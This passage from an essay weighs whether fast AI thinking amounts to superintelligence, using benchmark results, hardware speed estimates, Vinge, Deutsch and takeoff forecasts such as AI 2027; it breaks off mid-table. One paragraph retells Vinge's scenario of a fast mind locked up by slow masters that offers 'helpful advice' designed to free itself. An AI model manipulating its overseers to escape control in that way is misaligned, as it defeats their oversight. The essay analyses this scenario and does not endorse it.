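where p is the share of answers that are right at first, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a model is right half the time, revision helps whenever r is larger than d. If it is right 90% of the time, r has to be more than nine times as large as d. A model that is already good at a task therefore needs to be much better at finding real errors than at imagining them, and the same applies to a student checking an exam.

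Gema and colleagues' *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. One task was a simple counting question, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, surrounded by irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. In another, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some gave less weight to hours of study, the most informative factor, and more to plausible but less useful ones.

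Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to cause such failures, and they found no decline on standard arithmetic tests. They also tested only 2025 models. The results are evidence that more steps can strengthen a mistaken reading of a problem, as waiting longer does for a person with a negative drift rate, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Some failures come from forcing a model to reason longer than its training prepared it for. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, which blocks the marker that ends a model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that the model continues. Doing this a few times improved accuracy, but only to some extent. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) finds the method unstable in two small models and proposes keeping only a changing selection of the model's earlier thoughts in memory.

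Better training can keep longer reasoning from reducing accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. As reasoning got longer, the accuracy of an untrained model collapsed, and that of a model with standard reinforcement learning fluctuated without a clear benefit. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 77.1%. The peak came at only 35 to 40 tokens, so this is weak evidence about reasoning that runs to many thousands of tokens.

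Agents have a further difficulty because their actions can have lasting effects. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its own work after every two steps, it completed 55 of 160 office-style workflows instead of 78. Yang and colleagues also cite Kapoor et al., who tested 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark and found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

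### Chess and unfamiliar games

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) knew of no language model that had reached competition strength in chess by reasoning in words, although chess programs get stronger with every extra position they examine. Even strong reasoning models often blundered or suggested illegal moves. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older model, reached an estimated rating of about 1700 by predicting the next move without any reasoning.

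A search in words becomes less reliable as it gets longer, because the model can make an error at each step. If a model has a 99% chance of updating the board correctly after each move, it has only a 37% chance of making 100 updates without an error. Stockfish never makes this kind of mistake, so it can use millions of steps.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of teaching chess to a seven-billion-parameter model. Training it on written-out alpha-beta searches made it worse. Training it to name the best move immediately, followed by reinforcement learning, produced some of the best play, but the reasoning it then wrote often didn't match the move it chose. In those cases, the move's quality must have come largely from what the network had learned about positions. Training on sequences of several good moves worked about as well and kept the reasoning consistent with the move.

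These findings may be out of date. The strongest chess-playing reasoning model the paper names is OpenAI's o3, from 2025, and the paper appeared before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models have improved greatly at ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules, unlike those of chess, the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the best score in July 2026 was 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%.

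That score depended on how much of its earlier reasoning Astra could keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it keeps its reasoning from one request to the next, in compressed form if the reasoning gets long.

| Effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
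| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model kept only its notes, going from low to max effort more than tripled the score, though low effort did worse than none. When it kept its reasoning, every score rose above 96% and the effort setting made almost no difference. A model that loses its reasoning has to spend many of its steps working out again what it already knew. This resembles Salthouse's simultaneity mechanism, in which early results fade before a slow thinker can use them. A faster model with the same gaps in its memory would repeat the same work more quickly.

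According to OpenAI's announcement, Astra also beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. This baseline counts actions instead of minutes, so it measures how much a player learns from each move, not how fast the player thinks.

### People and agents with the same amount of time

In November 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, a direct comparison of AI agents and human experts. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making code for a graphics processor run faster or using small experiments to predict the best design for a large model. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview did the same tasks. The solution everyone started with scored 0, and a strong solution prepared in advance scored 1.

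With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents. The agents lost on the longer budgets even though they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people.

The longer time budgets combined several attempts and counted the best one. The experts' 32 hours were four eight-hour attempts, while the agents' time was split into many runs of half an hour to two hours. An expert could therefore build on a full day's work, but an agent started again with each run and benefited mainly from having more chances.

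OpenAI found a similar pattern in 2025 with PaperBench, a benchmark in which people and AI agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch. On three of the papers, an agent using o1 led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours, the best of three human attempts averaged 41%, while o1 scored 27%.

Both experiments used models that are now about two years old, and current models handle much longer tasks. One of the tests in the Intelligence Index, AA-Briefcase, consists of multi-week projects with thousands of source files, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. But AA-Briefcase compares models only with each other, so it can't replace an experiment like RE-Bench, in which people work under the same time limits.

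A simple model explains how agents can be much faster and still fall behind. Suppose that after t hours a system's score is

score = a + b log₂ t

Here a is the score after one hour and b is the gain from each doubling of time. Running the system k times as fast adds b log₂ k, which is the same amount however long the task is. If people have a larger b, their advantage grows with every doubling of time and eventually exceeds any fixed amount. The time at which they overtake the agent is multiplied by

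k^(b_agent / (b_people − b_agent))

Suppose people overtake an agent after eight hours, roughly as they did in RE-Bench. The table shows when they would overtake it if it were ten times as fast.

| Agent's gain per doubling, compared with people's | New overtaking time |
|---|---|
| none | 8 hours |
| one quarter | 17 hours |
| one half | 80 hours |
| three quarters | 8,000 hours |

A speedup therefore helps a system most when it already makes good use of time. Improving its use of time also helps directly. If an agent gains half as much from each doubling of time as people do, and people overtake it at eight hours, then raising its gain to three quarters of theirs would delay that to 64 hours, with its speed and one-hour score unchanged. If it started ahead and gained as much from each doubling as people do, they would never overtake it.

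Real scores don't follow a logarithmic curve forever, and some of the time in these tasks is spent running experiments, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Still, the first row of the table is close to what happened to o1 on PaperBench. If o1 had run ten times as fast, it might have reached its plateau after six minutes instead of an hour, and people would still have overtaken it after about a day.

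## The argument that a fast human-level mind would be superintelligent

The agents on RE-Bench and PaperBench worked faster than people but made worse use of long stretches of time. The argument for speed superintelligence begins with a mind that thinks as well as a person and then speeds it up. It has three premises:

1. A machine can run a human-level mind many times faster than a brain does.
2. A mind running that fast does years of thinking in days.
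3. Years of thinking produce results that no person could reach in days.

If all three are true, a fast human-level mind would get results in days that no person could match in that time. Whether that makes it superintelligent depends on whom it is compared with. Bostrom describes a superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would outperform any person who had the same deadline, but not necessarily a person who had 10,000 times as long. It also might not outperform all the world's researchers working together, because there are millions of them and it would do only as much thinking as 10,000 people who never rested. Its advantage over those researchers would be greatest on problems whose steps have to be done one after another.

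In the passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom says that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds, which is right for a book that takes a person ten hours. The outside world would seem almost still. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it fall for several hours, and have time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a little too long, since a cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes to the emulation. *Superintelligence 5* adds that such a mind might cope with its slow surroundings by being very small or living in a virtual world.

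Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses much lower figures. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" whose members take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this range on the AI systems of the time, which needed a couple of seconds to read a page and perhaps 20 seconds to write one. He repeated the range in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he also wrote that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but that the country would take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. His geniuses are also smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, so his predictions about them aren't based on speed alone.

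### From transistor speeds to thinking speeds

The largest estimates of the speedup factor come from comparing components. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion clock cycles in that time, ten million times as many. Bostrom also estimates that an artificial neuron would be a million times as fast as a biological one.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row to reproduce one neural spike. Since transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second, the computer would still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. The supplement acknowledges that there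 is no agreement on how much computation that takes, but says it would be surprising if it needed well over a thousand more steps in series.

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected that a clock cycle is not a unit of thought. He worked through the delays on an A100, an AI chip that runs at about 1.4 billion cycles a second. Reaching even the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. A matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and about 100 microseconds if it is to use the chip efficiently. A model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer has to do 200 of them in order for every token:

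200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

The chip can work on many texts at once in those 20 milliseconds, but each text grows by only 50 tokens a second. Erdil put this at about 20 words a second, compared with one for a person typing quickly, so the advantage is about 20 times rather than ten million.

He also argued that better thinking tends to be slower. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5 because it was larger, but he would say that GPT-4 thinks faster on hard tasks. He wrote that anyone who judges by raw speed should conclude that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. He found that machines had no advantage in total computation. By a common estimate, a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about as many as one H100 and enough to run the language models of 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

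One commenter replied, fairly, that the objection applies equally to brains, because a neuron firing isn't a thought either. Erdil shows that the ratio of ten million doesn't measure thinking speed, but the true ratio could still be large. Another commenter suggested timing people and machines on tasks that both can do, and thought language models were already 10 to 100 times as fast by that measure.

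A third commenter estimated what purpose-built hardware could achieve. Hardware with a separate multiplying circuit for each of a model's 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as one H100 has, and might run a million times as fast as a brain. Erdil answered that a chip with 10^15 such circuits, a rough figure for a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second, which would limit how fast its parts could work in step. The commenter proposed dividing the circuits among about 10,000 chips, with a cluster of chips for each layer. Erdil considered the scheme speculative, and nobody has built anything like it.

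In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), Gwern argued that the speeds of existing services are weak evidence of what is possible. The chipmaker Cerebras was already running a 70-billion-parameter model at 1,500 tokens a second, 30 times Erdil's figure. Gwern listed ten ways to increase speed further, including terser reasoning, merging several layers into one, and a chip with a single model's weights built permanently into its circuits. He wouldn't be surprised if all ten together cut the time to write a program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds.

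Several of these methods change the model, so the result isn't simply the same mind running faster. Merging layers or removing connections can make a model less capable, the trade-off Erdil described. Gwern suggests compensating by running ten fast models in parallel and having another pick the best answer. As with the programming problems in the last section, this helps only if the answers differ and the model choosing between them can identify a good one.

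Erdil's own figures also allow higher speeds. If every multiplication took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. This calculation ignores the time chips need to communicate. Reaching that speed would also require spreading a large model over many chips and leaving much of their capacity idle, so the figure of 50 is closer to an economic limit than a physical one.

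Speeds reported in 2026 support this. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest provider using graphics processors and 23 times the median. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 750 tokens a second with no loss of quality, 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5. The table uses Erdil's conversion of 50 tokens to 20 words and his typing speed of one word a second.

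| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of typing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 43 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest on graphics processors | 146 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 300 |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 392 |

Ordinary services still run at about the speed Erdil calculated. Amodei noted in 2024 that the effects of larger models and more powerful chips on speed had roughly cancelled out, and that still seems true for these services. Customers with access to special hardware can now far exceed his upper figure of 100. Graphics processors are also catching up. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that they generate Astra's tokens up to eight times as fast as in standard mode. Both "up to" figures come from companies that sell the hardware.

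The speedup factor of a whole mind compares how long a person and a model take to finish the same work to the same standard. None of these numbers measures that, because people think about much more than they type, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words to reach a conclusion that a person sees at once.

Brain emulation, Bostrom's own example, is a harder case, because the computer has to reproduce what the neurons do and can't reach similar results with less computation. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered the possibility that molecules inside each neuron do much of the brain's computing. Microchips are larger than molecules, so a simulation that had to follow every molecule might never run as fast as a living brain, let alone faster. Dennett was prepared to bet a considerable sum that only an organic brain could control behaviour as quick and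 clever as that of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*.

He admitted that there was little evidence that molecules inside the cell compute. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that their signals would spread through the cell too slowly to be useful. Language models have since shown that electronics can hold a clever conversation faster than any person, so the first premise now looks safe for speedups in the tens and perhaps the low hundreds. The only support for a speedup of 10,000 is a calculation from the speeds of the components.

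### Long thinking at high speed

Even the speeds in Amodei's range satisfy the second premise. A machine that never stops and runs at 100 times human speed does 2,400 hours of thinking in a day, which is more than most people work in a year. At ten times human speed, the same amount of thinking takes ten days. The premise also requires the mind to keep thinking productively for that long, and there is much less evidence that it can. On PaperBench, o1 made little progress after the first hour, and an hour at ten times human speed is equivalent to only ten hours of human thinking.

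Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, guessed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a mind like ours running a million times as fast would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 years of thinking, so he was assuming that the mind could keep going for a very long time before it burned out.

Vinge still thought such a mind would be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a year for the prisoner is 32 seconds for the masters. He wrote that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

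### Vinge's dog

Vinge called this kind of fast thinking weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would involve more than "cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". He found it hard to say what the difference would be, but he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would arrive at even one human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagined only the weak kind, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future. Bostrom similarly thinks that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more than processing speed.

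The dog is a challenge to the third premise. It suggests that years of thinking yield new results only for a mind that already has the means to produce them. The formula for repeated attempts from the last section makes this more exact. Suppose a mind has a probability p of finding a particular idea in each year of thinking. If it runs k times as fast, its chance of finding the idea within one calendar year is

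1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per year of thinking | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Speed makes an enormous difference in the first two rows and very little in the third. The dog is in the last row. The low-scoring SAT students who gained nothing from extra time were also in that row over the few minutes that mattered.

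The physicist David Deutsch denies that people could be in the dog's position. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that a brain, like a computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. If we lack the speed or memory to understand something, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that we would still fail to understand, Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

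One commenter on the post distinguished computing something from understanding it. He wrote that with an endless notebook and unlimited time he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still not understand the result. Another noted that people can't easily check the claim, because no human could point to an idea that no human could think of. A third argued that memory limits alone put some theories out of reach, since a brain can hold only so much and nobody can wipe and reload it.

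Even if Deutsch's claim is true, it helps the third premise less than it may seem to, because it concerns what a mind can do eventually. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he grants that some travelling salesman problems would take longer than the age of the universe. He also says that a person who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear rather than logic would have to learn much more than a new language before understanding quantum computers. What matters for such a person is "whether the existing software is conceptually ready", so extra speed would help only during or after a long education.

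Deutsch and Vinge nearly agree about what limits a dog's mind. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. Vinge says that a dog's mind might achieve something different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Both attribute the animal's limits to its program. They disagree about whether any program could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's, and no experiment with people or dogs can settle that.

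Deutsch also expects that speed won't give machines a lasting advantage, since people could use the same technology to make their own thinking just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a human brain's speed and memory so easily, and machines would have the advantage until someone did.

Dennett wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He imagined two machines running the same program, one of which was built from beer cans and string and ran a million times slower. Only the fast one could steer a body through the world, and he thought we might reasonably say that it alone has a mind.

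Dennett said that a mind's speed matters relative to its surroundings. If everything important in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind a hundred times slower would lose nothing. His argument therefore shows what a mind loses by falling behind its surroundings, but it gives much less support to the idea that a mind already fast enough would gain from running faster. In one of his examples, the control program for a missile defence system runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. A program a thousand times faster than necessary would stop no more missiles than one that was just fast enough.

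The required speed rises, though, when there are competitors. In financial trading, Gwern notes, a firm that is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can beat people at rock-paper-scissors every time by detecting which shape they are about to make, without any understanding of its opponents. Gwern says that speed, precision and intelligence can each substitute for the others, though at the extremes it may take a very large gain in one to make up for a small loss in another.

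Much of the dispute comes from treating three different cases as one. In a race, being slightly faster than the opponent can decide the outcome. If a mind already knows how to go about solving a problem, speed multiplies how much it gets done. If it lacks a concept that the problem requires, speed helps very little unless the mind can use the extra time to acquire that concept.

### Indirect reach

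Unlike a dog, a human-level mind given a thousand years could use them to study, write software to help itself and look for better ways to understand the problem. In this way a speed superintelligence could build the other forms of superintelligence, which is what Bostrom means by indirect reach.

In the formula, p would then rise as the mind learns. If p stayed at one in a million per year, a mind would need about 690,000 years of thinking for an even chance of finding the idea. If learning doubled p every ten years, the mind would need about 155 years. That is longer than anyone lives, but a mind running at 100 times human speed would do that much thinking in about 19 months. The dog would still gain nothing, because its p is zero and doubling zero gives zero. The result depends heavily on how fast p grows, and one doubling per decade is only an illustrative rate.

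Human history is the best evidence that minds like ours can improve their own representations. Vinge points out that people can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. People invented writing, algebra and computers with brains that have probably changed little in thousands of years. But these inventions took many people with different ideas, who constantly tested those ideas against the world and against each other's, so one fast mind working alone might do worse.

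It's also unclear how much of that progress was limited by thinking time. Amodei uses the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. It took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used as a general tool for editing genes. The facts were already available, which suggests that the bottleneck was thinking, but probably not time to think, since a whole profession had those 25 years. Amodei observes that a small number of researchers make most discoveries of this kind, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this as a sign of skill, which supports the case for better minds more than for faster ones.

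In a discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter Phil Goetz said he had counted significant advances using four different lists. He found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as he thinks the number of scientists grew. He attributed the decline to the scientific community being unable to absorb most of what its members discover. A physicist who worked on graphene, a material one atom thick, attributed it to the problems getting harder. The first experiments needed only a flake of graphene with a few wires attached, but a few years later a publishable result required stacking several flawless layers in exact positions.

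The two explanations have opposite implications for a fast mind. It would avoid most of the trouble Goetz describes, because it would know all its own results, but it would still run out of easy problems, and sooner than anyone else. Goetz's figures are only suggestive, since he didn't publish the data with his comment.

AI systems have provided some direct evidence of indirect reach. AlphaZero used search to improve the network that guided its search, and a Claude model used its reasoning to find a better algorithm for 3-SAT. Harris says that OpenAI's models helped make one of them faster by optimising the software behind Astra's Ultrafast mode. Philippe Tillet, who leads that work at OpenAI, says that Astra can write very efficient low-level programs for Nvidia's chips. The optimisation didn't make Astra smarter, and Harris doesn't say how much of the eightfold gain in speed came from the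 models.

In each of these successes, a computer could quickly check whether a game was won, a proof was valid or a program ran faster. A mind without such a check can spend its extra time becoming more confident in a mistake. KataGo still misjudged large rings of stones after millions of practice games, and it began to correct the error only after outsiders had found it. When the check is a laboratory experiment, faster thinking doesn't make it finish sooner.

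The mind also has to keep what it learns. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so its discoveries last only as long as its notes or stored reasoning. Keeping that reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra greatly on ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't change the network. That requires training the network further or training a new one, which for a large model takes many chips weeks or months. A researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast still has to wait for the training to finish.

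## How speed enters forecasts of AI takeoff

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when they speed up only part of it. The same law shows how much waiting for results limits a faster researcher. If a share f of research time goes into thinking, and thinking runs k times as fast, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 70 days of thinking and 30 of waiting for results. If the thinking is ten times as fast, it takes 7 days and the project takes 37, which makes the project 2.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave 30 days of waiting, so the project can't become more than 3.3 times as fast. If thinking takes 95 of the 100 days, a tenfold speedup in thinking makes the project 6.9 times as fast, and the limit is 20 times.

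| Share of time spent thinking | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

In the first row, a mind running 1,000 times as fast finishes only slightly sooner than one running 10 times as fast. In the last row, it finishes in about a tenth of the time. A forecast about very fast minds therefore depends heavily on the small share of research time that isn't spent thinking.

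### Kelly's objection and the replies to it

Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, he argues that science consists largely of waiting. He says nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading all the papers and thinking about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, but not to produce immortality or nuclear fusion within days.

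One reply is that a fast mind could experiment on simulations. Kelly accepts that simulated cells could run much faster than real ones, but says that people would have to test the simulations against real cells, at the cells' own pace. A reader of his essay answered that once a model captures enough of reality, experimenting on it is a kind of thinking. This is a good answer in fields that already have accurate models, but in other fields researchers would first have to build one, and Kelly's objection applies to that work.

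AI research is an easier case than biology because most of its experiments are computations. Researchers can make them smaller, stop them early or run them on faster chips. They also have some choice over which experiments to run, and Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, base their answer to Amdahl's law on this. They imagine an AI that is no faster than people at carrying out experiments, which takes up half of research time, but much better at choosing them. Research could then go more than twice as fast, although Amdahl's law seems to forbid it. If each experiment teaches N times as much, the formula becomes

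N / ((1 − f) + f/k)

With f = 0.7, k = 10 and N = 2, research runs 5.4 times as fast, well above the supposed limit of 3.3.

The formula leaves open how much of N comes from speed. A mind that runs k times as fast can think k times as long about each experiment, but the extra thought may add little. If every doubling of thought made an experiment 10% more informative, a thousandfold speedup would raise N to only 2.6. A mind with better judgement could reach a higher N without being faster.

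Kokotajlo and Lifland apply this reasoning to an AI that makes coding about 100 times as fast but leaves the choice of experiments to people. They think a company could run smaller experiments, catch more bugs before a run starts, stop failed runs early and lend most of its chips to whichever team was ready to use them. They estimate that these changes would make research about five times as fast. By Amdahl's law alone, coding would have to take up 81% of research time to produce that speedup, so their estimate depends on using chips better as well as on saving time. When they used the same method for an AI that does all the research, they got a 417-fold speedup and rejected it as too high. This makes the fivefold estimate less convincing too.

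Research in pure mathematics may not involve waiting for any outside process. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* imagines a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed. The commenter expects progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast, because the extra copies would add to the gain from speed.

### Faster researchers compared with more researchers

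Forecasters often write the output of N researchers working in parallel as N^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, ten researchers produce about 3.2 times as much as one (√10), because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. This loss is called the parallelisation penalty. One researcher running ten times as fast produces ten times as much if nothing else limits the work, because each piece of work can build on the last.

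The difference matters when a company decides how to use its chips. Suppose it can run 900 AI researchers at human speed, or fewer at proportionally higher speeds. With λ = 0.5, the 900 produce as much as 30 researchers would without the penalty. Thirty researchers at 30 times human speed produce as much as 164, and one at 900 times human speed produces as much as 900. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* similarly argues that if a company can't get more chips, making its existing researchers faster should help somewhat, even if adding researchers doesn't.

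The values of λ in these forecasts are mostly guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated by brainstorming that 30 times as many researchers would triple the rate of progress, with a range of 1.5 to 6 times. This implies an exponent of 0.32, with a range of 0.12 to 0.53. They assumed that experiments were already short of chips, so their figure reflects some of that shortage as well as the inefficiency of working in parallel. Greenblatt and Lifland use about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Forecasters also mention a pessimistic figure of about 0.4, which seems to come from studies of software engineering.

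Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that no fixed exponent can be right for very large numbers of researchers (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). An exponent of λ = 0.5 implies that a million researchers work 1,000 times as fast as one, and that a trillion work a million times as fast. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell proposes that the methods available for dividing and recombining work limit how many researchers a project can use at any moment.

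A growing AI workforce speeds up research only as fast as the methods for coordinating researchers improve. If those methods improve more slowly than the workforce grows, an explosion in progress takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, it never happens. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share all their records. Trammell expects this to raise the limit on research speed once, perhaps by a lot, but not to remove it. He also notes that experiments are partly serial, so faster chips can shorten them in ways that extra chips can't.

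Trammell suggests measuring the penalty directly. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how much each group achieves in a fixed time. They would learn at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He says hardly anyone has studied this.

### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland assess the value of speed by imagining three companies with the same total computing power and considering what a company would lose by being slower.

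| Company | Working time | Employees | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | one week | 800 | none above the median |
| NormalCorp | one year | 4,000 | as at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | all world-class |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, he argues that it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the speed at which people work is special.

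One possible explanation is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so a large cut to either would hurt much more than an equally large increase would help. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the wheat, but a hundred times as much water on the same land barely helps. Greenblatt replies that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so research doesn't seem to depend on a narrow balance. In the online discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's post, a reader objected that research is limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which hasn't grown in the same way. This weakens Greenblatt's reply, because more chips don't allow more of these experiments if the models grow just as fast.

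Another difficulty is that people need time to get started on anything, so they may do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week. If so, SlowCorp's weakness is a poorer guide to what AutomatedCorp would gain.

Greenblatt's figure of 20 already allows for a severe shortage of chips. With an exponent of 0.3, having 50 times as many employees gives a 3.2-fold gain. Making them 50 times faster raises the gain to 160-fold, before any allowance for better researchers, so he has cut it at least eightfold to reach 20.

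### Changing the speed in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. Its takeoff forecast has four milestones. For each one, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much faster AI software would improve with the new AI's help, and how long people would take to reach the next milestone on their own with a fixed supply of chips.

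| Milestone | Speedup of progress | Years for people alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher in skill. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human by twice the gap between a company's median researcher and its best, and artificial superintelligence has a similar lead on every mental task. The definitions of the three research milestones also include speed. At each one, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes its tasks 30 times as fast as the best person.

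To estimate how much the speed helps, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the computing power researchers have per hour of thought. A workforce that runs 30 times as fast on the same chips has a thirtieth as much. Using informal polls, one of which had six respondents, they guessed that researchers with a tenth of their usual computing power would make progress at 40% of the usual rate, and they extended this to 22% for researchers with a thirtieth. Thirty times the speed at 22% of the usual rate gives about seven times as much progress. They then multiplied by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

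With this rule, we can change the speed while holding everything else fixed. At ten times human speed, progress is 4 times as fast (10 × 0.4) instead of 7 times. At 100 times human speed, it is 16 times as fast (100 × 0.4 × 0.4).

The effect on the length of the takeoff follows from the way their simulation works, with the multiplier rising exponentially between milestones. If people would need T years for a stage, and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂ during it, the stage takes

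(T / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

With T = 19 and a rise from 25 to 250, this gives 0.30 years, the same as their published median. The next stage takes 0.16 years, also as published. The table repeats the calculation at other speeds, scaling all later multipliers by the same factor.

| Speed compared with people | Gain from speed alone | Multiplier for superhuman AI researcher | Time from there to superintelligence |
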